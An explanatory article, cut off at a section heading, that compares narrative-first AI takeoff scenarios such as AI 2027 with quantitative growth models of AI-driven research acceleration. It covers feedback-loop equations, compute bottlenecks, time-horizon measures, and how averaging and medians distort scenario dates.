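# Growth Models and Expert Narratives as Ways to Build AI Takeoff Scenarios

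## What AI takeoff scenarios are and the two orders of building them

An AI takeoff scenario describes how artificial intelligence might go from doing part of AI research to greatly exceeding human experts. Forecasters call that period the takeoff and measure its speed by the time between two named milestones. Most such scenarios are based on a feedback loop in which AI that helps with AI research produces better AI, which then helps more. Scenario builders disagree about how strong the loop is and how soon shortages of computing power or workable ideas would weaken it.

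The best-known AI takeoff scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose systems go from automating its programming to superintelligence in about a year, while China steals one of them and a committee votes on whether to slow down. Other scenarios consist mostly of numbers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) feeds three assumed paths of AI capability into an economic model to project growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030. Model-first builders, such as Korinek and colleagues, run a quantitative model before they write any story, while narrative-first builders start with experts' accounts of what will happen and add or check the numbers afterwards.

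### What people use scenarios for

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained the reason for writing a scenario in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Many people had predicted some kind of AI takeover, he said, but few had worked through what it would look like. A concrete sequence of events gives critics something specific to reject and helps those who agree decide what to work on first. Lifland added that a story reaches more readers than an abstract argument and feels more real to them.

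That last reason overlaps with persuasion. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a policy scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, and Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published much earlier dates for the takeoff and called for a pause in frontier AI development.

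Planners want to test a policy against a range of futures. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, offers policymakers five scenarios that CFG describes as "not predictive". The RAND study *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* contrasts a world of autonomous AI agents with a world of narrow tools, and includes a similar warning against reading either as a prediction. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions about AI and see the resulting economy. A planner may deliberately choose an unlikely future because it would do the most damage, which would be a mistake in a forecast.

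### Scenario, forecast and distribution

A point forecast is a single value, such as a year. A probability distribution spreads belief over all the possible values. A scenario describes a course of events in which one thing leads to another, and it may or may not have a probability assigned to it.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) contains both a point forecast and a rough distribution. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the best AI would complete in about half of attempts by the end of the year. The middle guess, 24 hours, is a point forecast. Adding a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 gives a rough distribution. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast much too cautious. A scenario on the same subject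 would describe a company releasing such a model in a particular month and what its rivals did next.

Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. Lifland told AXRP that the team aimed for the most plausible story it could write at that level of detail, but that it included particulars, such as the exact goals the AIs end up with, that it considered perhaps 10 or 20 percent likely. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't fix this, because the resulting story has too few surprises. If each month has a 3 percent chance of a drastic surprise, then in any given month the most likely outcome is that nothing drastic happens, but the chance of at least one surprise over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent.

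The title of *AI 2027* can also mislead readers. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later, so they thought the events would more likely than not come after 2027.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives 20 percent to each of fifty events, about ten should happen. Checking calibration requires stated probabilities and many events, and a single scenario with no probability attached provides neither. If events differ from the scenario, its writers can fairly answer that they described one of many possible futures, and even a match wouldn't show whether they should have given it 5 percent or 50. Adding a probability afterwards would help only a little, because a stated 10 percent is compatible with the scenario either happening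 or not.

Authors can still grade a scenario in other ways. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. This is useful evidence about the speed of progress, but it doesn't establish how much confidence in the scenario was justified.

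Some scenario builders leave out probabilities because they think they face deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term for situations where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of different outcomes. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* takes a similar definition from Robert Lempert and colleagues (2003). In such cases, RAND advises looking for policies that perform tolerably well across many futures instead of the best policy for one expected future. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) likewise called scenario analysis for advanced AI "possible and wise" even when nobody knows the scenarios' relative likelihoods.

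### Milestones and measures

The AI Futures Project divides the takeoff by milestones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an automated coder as an AI that the leading AI company would fire its human software engineers to keep, if it had to choose between them and using AI for coding. With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. No company is likely to test either of these choices cleanly, so deciding when the first two milestones arrived will be partly a matter of judgment.

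Effective compute, the usual measure of what goes into a model, is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. If a company trains with four times the computing power, using methods that need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute rises twelvefold. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge that "the same result" has no meaning until someone picks a test of capability.

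Uplift is how many times faster people work because of AI assistance, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which work it covers. Coding uplift covers only programming, while research uplift covers all the labor of AI research. Accelerating progress itself is harder than raising either, because research also requires experiments, and faster staff do not speed up the chips that run them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated progress at the AI company Anthropic in late 2026, and Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress from that estimate. They stress that this matters much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

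Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It matters because an AI that writes flawless code for badly chosen experiments still wastes scarce computing power. Evidence on whether AI models have it is mixed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, matched human experts on research tasks whose answers a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task whose results can't be checked that way, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

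The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure it. METR times skilled contractors on most of the tasks, has the AI attempt each task six times, and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. The 50 percent rate is an average across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can differ widely from it. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt.

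Forecasters like the time-horizon measure because it has grown steadily, but it is an awkward way to measure progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which included far longer tasks. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

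### The two orders of work

Unstated beliefs, or tacit assumptions, shape every scenario. Where they enter depends partly on whether the model or the narrative comes first. Model-first work runs roughly as follows.

1. **Choose equations.** The modelers decide what produces progress and how the inputs combine. They publish the equations, but seldom a full account of what they left out.
2. **Set parameters.** The modelers take some values from data and guess others. The values are on record, the grounds for a guess often only in part.
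3. **Run.** A computer draws values from the stated ranges, often thousands of times, and calculates a path for each draw. Nobody makes a new judgment here, and the code documents the step.
4. **Select runs.** An analyst picks the paths worth telling. Readers can check the choice only if the analyst writes down the rule.
5. **Write.** A writer supplies the governments, companies and motives that the equations lack. These judgments reach the page as events, usually without an argument.

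Narrative-first work puts the writer's judgments near the beginning.

1. **Gather experts.** An organizer decides whom to ask. A list of names may appear in print; the reasons for it rarely do.
2. **Draft a storyline.** The experts or a writer decide what leads to what. The draft preserves the events they chose, and the rejected ones mostly vanish.
3. **Attach numbers.** The authors or hired forecasters add dates and quantities, which are easy to see and sometimes come with a separate justification.
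4. **Test.** Reviewers, players in a tabletop exercise or a model look for weak points. The organizer chooses the test and decides how much of the result to publish.
5. **Revise.** The authors decide which objections count. The final text shows the changes they accepted and is silent on the rest.

Models, like stories, can contain unstated assumptions. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project's takeoff model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI before it can benefit from a new algorithm. This effectively set that time to zero, an assumption nobody had argued for, and correcting it lowered the model's estimated chance of very fast takeoffs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also found that they had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Some of them had assumed no slowdown, while their supplementary materials implied that they had adjusted for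 one. All of the code was public, but reading it would not have shown whether each forecaster's dates allowed for a slowdown.

### One belief as a parameter and as a plot event

Take the belief that AI will soon speed up research. In the simplest model that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead offer, it becomes three numbers for coding uplift. Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. The subtraction is there because an uplift of 1 means no help at all, so that only the excess measures what AI contributes. The waiting time is

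$$t = d \cdot \log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

where *d* is the doubling time, *U₀* the uplift today and *U_AC* the uplift at which coding is automated. With Kokotajlo's numbers, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2028.

Anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the forecast date moves. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. Lowering today's uplift to 1.2, the upper end of what one METR study measured, delays it by nearly a year. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the three forecasters derived from staff surveys at Anthropic, brings it forward to late 2027. Kokotajlo chose the slower five months partly out of deference to colleagues whose "subjective sense" was that growth was slower. An expert's hunch therefore moves the date by half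 a year, though readers can see where it enters the formula.

*AI 2027* presents the same belief as an event. In early 2026, OpenBrain's use of AI for AI research begins to show results. Its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI, so one week of work yields what used to take a week and a half. Executives realize that anyone who stole the model would gain nearly the same speed-up, and Chinese intelligence starts planning the theft. The formula cannot represent these reactions. However, readers cannot change the size of the speed-up in the story and see what follows, so someone who expects 10 percent has to work out alone whether the theft would still be worth the risk.

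CFG gave the belief a third form, a yes-or-no condition on whether AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast. This makes it convenient to sort futures into groups, but it treats a 2.9-times speed-up the same as no speed-up at all.

### When story and model disagree

Few projects follow either list in order. CFG calls its own method "blended and pragmatic", and climate researchers have long deliberately alternated between storylines and model runs, an approach called story-and-simulation. Labeling a project model-first or narrative-first is therefore less informative than asking whether it revises the model or the narrative when the two conflict.

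When the forecasts and the story in *AI 2027* conflicted, the story was mostly kept, because the takeoff forecast came late and changing the story's dates would have required a lot of rewriting. In the group's later forecasts, the forecasters often openly override the model with their own judgment. In August 2026, for example, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but Halstead thought this was too confident and published 60 percent. Seeing a model's results can also influence the choice of inputs. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing their parameters, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift values.

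Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. Even the fastest version of their model, then three months old, had given that outcome a probability of less than 4 percent. They kept the equations and parameter ranges, discarded the simulated paths that did not match, and based a new forecast on the rest. It predicted a superhuman AI researcher by about February 2027, or somewhat later once they also required the paths to fit an estimate for May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The February date thus depends on a small minority of fast runs from a model whose builders were still trying to find out why it had been wrong.

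## How growth equations turn small differences into different takeoffs

Most people who model AI takeoff mathematically borrow from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In these models, research produces progress, but each gain takes more research than the last. Growth therefore fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. AI changes this because software can do some of the research, so better software also means more research. Whether growth then fades or accelerates depends mainly on two numbers.

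### The feedback loop

Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much a fixed amount of computing power achieves compared with today. Let *E* be research effort, the amount of research per year, including AI's help. Let *R* be the research stock, the total effort so far.

The first number, β, measures how fast ideas become harder to find. Each tenfold gain in efficiency needs β tenfold gains in the research stock. If β is 2, making software ten times as efficient takes a hundred times as much accumulated research. With both quantities set to 1 today,

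$$R = S^{\beta}$$

The second number, *M*, measures how much better software helps research. Each tenfold gain in efficiency raises effort by *M* tenfolds, so that

$$E = E_0 S^{M}$$

where *E₀* is today's effort. Effort is also the rate at which the stock grows. Replacing *S* with *R* raised to the power 1/β gives

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = E_0 R^{M/\beta}$$

The stock grows in proportion to itself raised to the power *M*/β.

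When *M* is smaller than β, better software speeds up research, but not enough to offset the rising difficulty. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *M* is half of β, for example, the stock eventually grows with the square of time. When *M* equals β, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same amount of time.

When *M* is larger than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. Hardware, training data or the limits of intelligence would stop the process earlier. But if those limits are far away, the equation could still describe an enormous rise in capability before it stops applying.

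### Doubling times and averages

The ratio *M*/β is hard to picture, so the AI Futures Project converts it into *b*, the ratio between one doubling time of research uplift and the next. Doubling the uplift requires the research stock to grow by a factor of 2 to the power β/*M*. The following doubling requires that many times as much new research, but twice the effort is now available to do it. Hence

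$$b = 2^{\beta/M - 1}$$

Doublings come at a steady pace when *b* is 1 and speed up when *b* is lower. The value of *b* can't fall below 0.5, however strong the feedback is.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, which multiply uplift about a thousandfold, then take (1 − *b*¹⁰)/(1 − *b*) years, or 10 years if *b* = 1. At *b* = 0.7, they take about 3.2 years, and the tenth doubling takes two weeks. At *b* = 1.2, they take 26 years, and the tenth doubling takes five. These scenarios look fairly similar early on, since the second doubling takes a little over eight months at *b* = 0.7 and a little over fourteen at *b* = 1.2.

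Suppose one expert thinks *b* is 0.7, another thinks it is 1.2, and an organizer wants a single estimate of the wait. Averaging the two values gives *b* = 0.95 and a wait of about 8 years. Averaging the two waits gives about 14.6 years, and converting both values back into *M*/β and averaging those gives about 4.7 years. The results differ because the wait doesn't rise linearly with *b*. Raising *b* from 0.95 to 1.2 lengthens the wait by 18 years, while lowering it to 0.7 shortens the wait by less than 5.

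All three averages describe a takeoff that neither expert expects. One expert thinks progress will run away within about three years, and the other thinks it will slow down for decades. A scenario based on 0.95 would show eight years of nearly steady acceleration, which would prepare readers for neither future. Running the equation separately for each expert keeps the disagreement visible. The organizer can still report an average afterwards, as long as readers know what it averages.

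Medians cause a similar problem when a writer takes dates from a set of simulations. Here are three invented runs:

| Run | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2028 | January 2038 | 10 years |
| B | January 2029 | January 2030 | 1 year |
| C | October 2030 | January 2032 | 1.25 years |
| Median | January 2029 | January 2032 | 1.25 years |

The median start and end dates of takeoff are three years apart, but the median takeoff lasts 15 months. The two dates come from different runs, B and C, so a writer who combines them into one "median story" describes a takeoff that is more than twice as long as the median and that no simulation produced.

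### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025 that divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it acquires the research taste of the best human researchers, at which point it can replace them. In the third, automated research carries it to superintelligence. The equations stay the same throughout, but different parts of them drive progress at each stage. The core is

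$$X = \left(\alpha C^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad E = T X, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta}E$$

*C* is computing power for experiments and *L* is coding labor, both adjusted for diminishing returns. Quadrupling the number of coders only doubles *L* at the default setting. *C* and *L* together determine *X*, the rate at which a company runs experiments. *T* is research taste, the value of each experiment compared with one chosen by a typical researcher. The last equation is equivalent to the rule that a tenfold gain in efficiency takes β tenfold gains in the research stock.

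Coding automation raises *L*, but since the median ρ is slightly negative, no amount of coding can make up for a lack of chips. The forecasters' 90 percent range for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up progress runs from 2 times to about 200 times. Beyond that speedup, further acceleration with the same chips has to come from better taste. The forecasters therefore ask whether doublings would get faster if AI had automated all the research and only its taste kept improving.

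In the median case, doublings wouldn't get faster. β is 0.315 and *M*, here counting only gains in taste, is 0.248, so a tenfold gain in efficiency requires about 2.07 times the research stock but makes each experiment only about 1.77 times as valuable. That gives a *b* of about 1.2. However, doublings do get faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and a scenario based on the median inputs would leave out that acceleration. In 17 percent of the simulations, *b* is 0.7 or less, which is at least as aggressive as the 2025 model published with *AI 2027*.

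The model's predicted takeoff can differ from the 26 years suggested by a *b* of 1.2, because the full simulations also include growing supplies of chips and further gains from automated coding, and the first doubling need not take a year. With Lifland's inputs, 26 percent of runs went from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43 percent in under three, and the median was about five years. Lifland's own forecast was faster, giving those two outcomes probabilities of 30 and 60 percent, mostly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI also speeds up chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

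The growth of taste is one of the model's weakest points. Lifland initially assumed that a one-in-a-thousand researcher gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. The model extends the same relationship to AIs far outside the human range, up to a ceiling. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would get roughly 50 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, but no human reaches that level, so nobody has data on it. To estimate how fast AI will climb this scale, the forecasters used how quickly earlier systems passed through the human range on other tasks.

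Small revisions to these inputs have large effects. In August 2026, after seeing early results from a test of research taste, Lifland raised the median rate at which AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 and the advantage of top researchers from 3.7 to 4, both increases of less than 10 percent. If the other inputs stay at their December values, these changes raise *M* to about 0.29 and lower *b* to about 1.07. The lower *b* alone would cut the ten-doubling time in the example from about 27 years to 14. Kokotajlo works with Lifland and uses the same equations, but his values, 3 and 4, would put *b* near 0.9, on the other side of the threshold, and the time at a little over 6 years.

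### How long each cycle takes

Ord explains why delays in the feedback loop, such as the retraining time that the forecasters added in August 2026, matter so much. The equation for the stock treats feedback as continuous, with each tiny improvement immediately helping to produce the next. But companies have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

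If every improvement cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any period, so growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date, no matter how much each cycle adds. Reaching infinity would require the cycles to shrink toward zero quickly enough. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real cycles could keep shrinking like this. Some improvements, such as editing the instructions around a fixed model, take seconds, but they probably run out quickly unless someone also improves the model.

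In the earlier example, suppose *b* is 0.7 but each doubling takes a full training cycle of at least three months. Ten doublings then take about 4.0 years instead of 3.2, and twenty take 6.5 years instead of 3.3. The minimum matters most in the part of a takeoff where the original equation predicts the fastest growth. Ord therefore expects that an explosion might begin at the pace of human research, speed up as cycles shorten, settle into a fast but steady exponential and finally level off.

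*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats the length of the development cycle as a limit once research is moving fast. It adds that when companies benefit from one another's improvements, the whole industry can pass the threshold for self-amplifying progress even if no company would pass it alone. Models of a single company miss this possibility. A scenario writer who invents one leading company with well-kept secrets is assuming, probably unintentionally, that other companies benefit little from the leader's improvements.

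Halstead, at the AI Futures Project, dealt with missing delays by hand. In a quarter of the simulated paths, Halstead set a minimum of six months between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. To allow for automated chip production, Halstead also drew each path's maximum length from four options: two years, five years, ten years or no limit. These are guesses, but anyone can see and replace them.

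### Whether computing power holds research back

Chip supplies can't grow much during a takeoff that lasts only months. If researchers need experiments to test their ideas, a company could have millions of AI researchers waiting for the same machines. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily labor can replace computing power. When σ is above 1, extra labor can make up for scarce computing power, perhaps through better-designed or smaller experiments. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits progress.

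*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this implies a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labor and computing power replace each other easily.

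Whitfill and Wu then tested the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, which keep growing. In that case, the relevant quantity is the number of such experiments a company can afford, and their price has risen faster than wages. Under this assumption, the same 27 observations give a σ of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

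If the estimate of σ above 1 is right, an explosion depends on whether feedback outpaces the rising difficulty of research, as in the simple equation. If the estimate below 1 is right and the supply of chips is fixed, an explosion can happen only if ideas become *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because it would mean that human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

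They don't claim to know which reading is right, and their data provide little evidence either way. They had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. A year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still found the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

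The AI Futures Model also treats labor and computing power as complements, with a median σ of about 0.87. Under Whitfill and Wu's condition, that would practically rule out an explosion from software alone, yet 38 percent of the model's simulations have accelerating doublings without extra chips. The main reason is that the model multiplies the whole output of experiments by research taste, *T*, so better judgment gets more out of the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat all labor as one quantity, so better judgment helps only in the way more labor would, and the shortage of chips limits its effect. Neither group has shown that its choice is right. The choice probably matters more than the exact value of σ, but the published parameter tables don't show it.

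### Whether many weak researchers equal one good one

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows, which it approximates by the number of human researchers. Software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. If that continues after AI takes over all the research, the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate, and much more advanced systems could follow within months on the same chips.

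In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to how such models count researchers. If research effort is a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students must be able to match the output of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many complementary tasks. Efficiency gains let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, while capability gains let AI do a larger share of the tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks that only humans can do, and capability gains alone spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

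For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli calculates a returns ratio, which must exceed 1. The ratio for efficiency is 1.07, based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio for capability is 3.45. That estimate uses METR's time horizons and assumes research work is distributed across short and long tasks so that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still requires humans.

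Both central estimates pass the test, but only 49 percent of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulated draws do. The lower of the two ratios decides the outcome, and its median is 0.99. A scenario built on the central estimates would therefore include an explosion that just over half of the draws don't produce. Tadepalli stresses that 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. The threshold also matters less than this count suggests. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 10.3 years at a ratio of 0.99 and 9.7 years at a ratio of 1.01.

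Differences further from the threshold matter much more. Tadepalli lists earlier estimates of the returns to software research, which correspond to *M*/β once AI does all the research. The table converts some of them into doubling times, assuming that the first doubling takes one year and that no effort is lost to researchers duplicating one another's work.

| Source of the estimate | Returns ratio | *b* | Ten doublings |
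|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.15 | 21 years |
| Inference efficiency of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.96 | 8.2 years |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.87 | 5.7 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.72 | 3.5 years |

These are only central values. Tadepalli's 95 percent interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52, which corresponds to about 3 years to more than 3,000 years. The upper figure is not a realistic forecast, since chip supplies and much else would change long before then, but it shows that a date calculated from these data means little without its range.

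The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. This ranking holds only within the model. Tadepalli includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments, so the ranking leaves out Whitfill and Wu's question.

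Progress outside software can also contribute to a takeoff. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others, along with an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The threshold still depends on whether feedback outweighs diminishing returns, but with more sources of feedback, the combined loop can sustain itself even if the software loop alone would fade.

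### Whether the equations fit AI research

The best argument for semi-endogenous models is that they handle changes in research effort. When effort grows as it has in the past, they reproduce past progress. When AI makes effort grow faster, they predict faster progress, while allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Extending a trend line can't do this. But the estimates of the returns to effort come from a period when staff, chips and progress were all growing fairly steadily, and a takeoff would break that pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that the returns to research outside steady growth still need to be measured, and that research taste still needs a proper model.

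Ord questions the form of the equation. Modelers use a power such as *M*/β largely because it is convenient, but this choice forces any faster-than-exponential growth to reach infinity in finite time. If growth is instead proportional to *A* log *A*, where *A* is the level of AI, then *A* grows faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord finds this form plausible if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers rises.

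It is also unclear what *A* should measure. Most of the models track efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. But even unlimited efficiency might leave an AI poor at work whose quality no one can check automatically. The choice of scale also affects the measured returns. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, so an economist studying the same games could find steady returns on the first scale and rapidly increasing returns on the second.

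Mathematics can show which of these assumptions would change a takeoff, and by roughly how much, but not which of them are true. Observing the start of a takeoff might not settle that either. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Someone who assumed the power-law equation would conclude that growth was heading for infinity. Ord points out that if growth rates kept rising by ten points a month, the measure would never reach infinity. Data from any limited period fit both kinds of future. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main phases of training, because a cycle that stops getting shorter would be an early sign that the fastest scenarios no longer apply.

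## Scenario sets made by running a growth model first

A growth model produces curves, and someone has to choose which ones to call scenarios. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model started this line of work in 2023. Davidson published probabilities for the length of takeoff but did not write narratives to go with them. The research group Epoch AI offers users ready-made sets of inputs. RAND ran one model under two sets of rules. The Anthropic Institute, a research body at Anthropic, chose inputs so that its results would cover the range of other people's predictions.

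### From 20 to 100 percent of tasks

Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, started from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI able to do any cognitive job, then projected steady progress in chips, algorithms and budgets to estimate when that training would become affordable. Davidson replaced the steady trends with growth equations in which progress in chips and software depends on research spending. In his model, AI also takes over part of that research before it can do all of it.

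The key input is the gap in effective compute between an AI that could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by value, and one that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, crossing a gap of size *G* takes this many years:

$$t = \frac{\log G}{\log g}$$

The crossing takes 5.7 years if growth is fivefold a year and two years if it is hundredfold. Davidson expected growth to be faster than fivefold and thought hundredfold growth was possible. In the simulations, AI's help with research shortened the crossing time by a factor of about 2.5.

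Davidson's best guess of a 10,000-fold gap in training compute rests largely on analogies, because nobody had built an AI that could do 20 percent of tasks or one that could do all of them. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If that difference is what takes a brain from doing less than 20 percent of tasks to doing all of them, a tenfold increase in training compute might be enough. Trends in language models at the time suggested a larger gap, since models were on course to master some tests with about 10,000 times less training compute than others. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold gap takes 17 months to cross and a 10,000-fold gap takes 5.7 years. Anyone who adopts Davidson's best guess therefore also adopts a view about how uneven AI's abilities will be.

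Assuming that full automation arrives by 2100, Davidson gave even odds that takeoff, measured by tasks in the whole economy, would last less than three years and a 25 percent chance that it would last less than one. When the same forecast is measured by tasks in AI research alone, which Davidson expected AI to start automating earlier, the chances fall to 30 and 10 percent. Davidson called these probabilities personal and not robust, and based them partly on the simulations and partly on further judgment after the runs.

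### GATE and its planner

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, includes a similar compute gap. In the model, investment buys computing equipment and research, more effective compute lets AI do more tasks, AI workers raise output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. A larger compute gap makes automation more gradual.

An imaginary planner decides how much to invest each year, aiming to give people as much consumption as possible over time. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much compute will be needed for automation. The modelers also assume that any task can be automated with enough compute and innovation. A planner who knows all this will invest heavily for years before the investment pays off.

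In Epoch AI's announcement of GATE (2025), investment in computing may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, and automation raises growth to between 2 and 20 times the historical rate of about 3 percent. With the default inputs, the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. The economy also grows by 23 percent in 2027 in the default run, which the modelers call "extremely unlikely" in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*.

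Users can restrain the planner with three settings. The first makes it undervalue research, because companies don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. The second makes it uncertain how much compute automation requires, so it invests more cautiously until larger training runs rule out some possibilities. The third makes it harder for displaced workers to move to other tasks. All three are off by default, so the standard run is not one the model's builders believe. A more believable run depends on the user's assumptions about investors and labor markets.

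GATE also has presets that set the inputs to their median, 5th-percentile or 95th-percentile values. A preset that sets many inputs to their 95th percentile describes a much rarer future than "95th percentile" suggests. For example, the chance that three independent inputs all exceed their 95th percentiles is 1 in 8,000. In its documentation, Epoch AI recommends GATE for general patterns and warns that its exact numbers are far less reliable. The software sometimes fails to find the planner's best plan, so when a result looks strange, it helps to change the inputs slightly and check whether the result persists.

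### Tool World and Agent World

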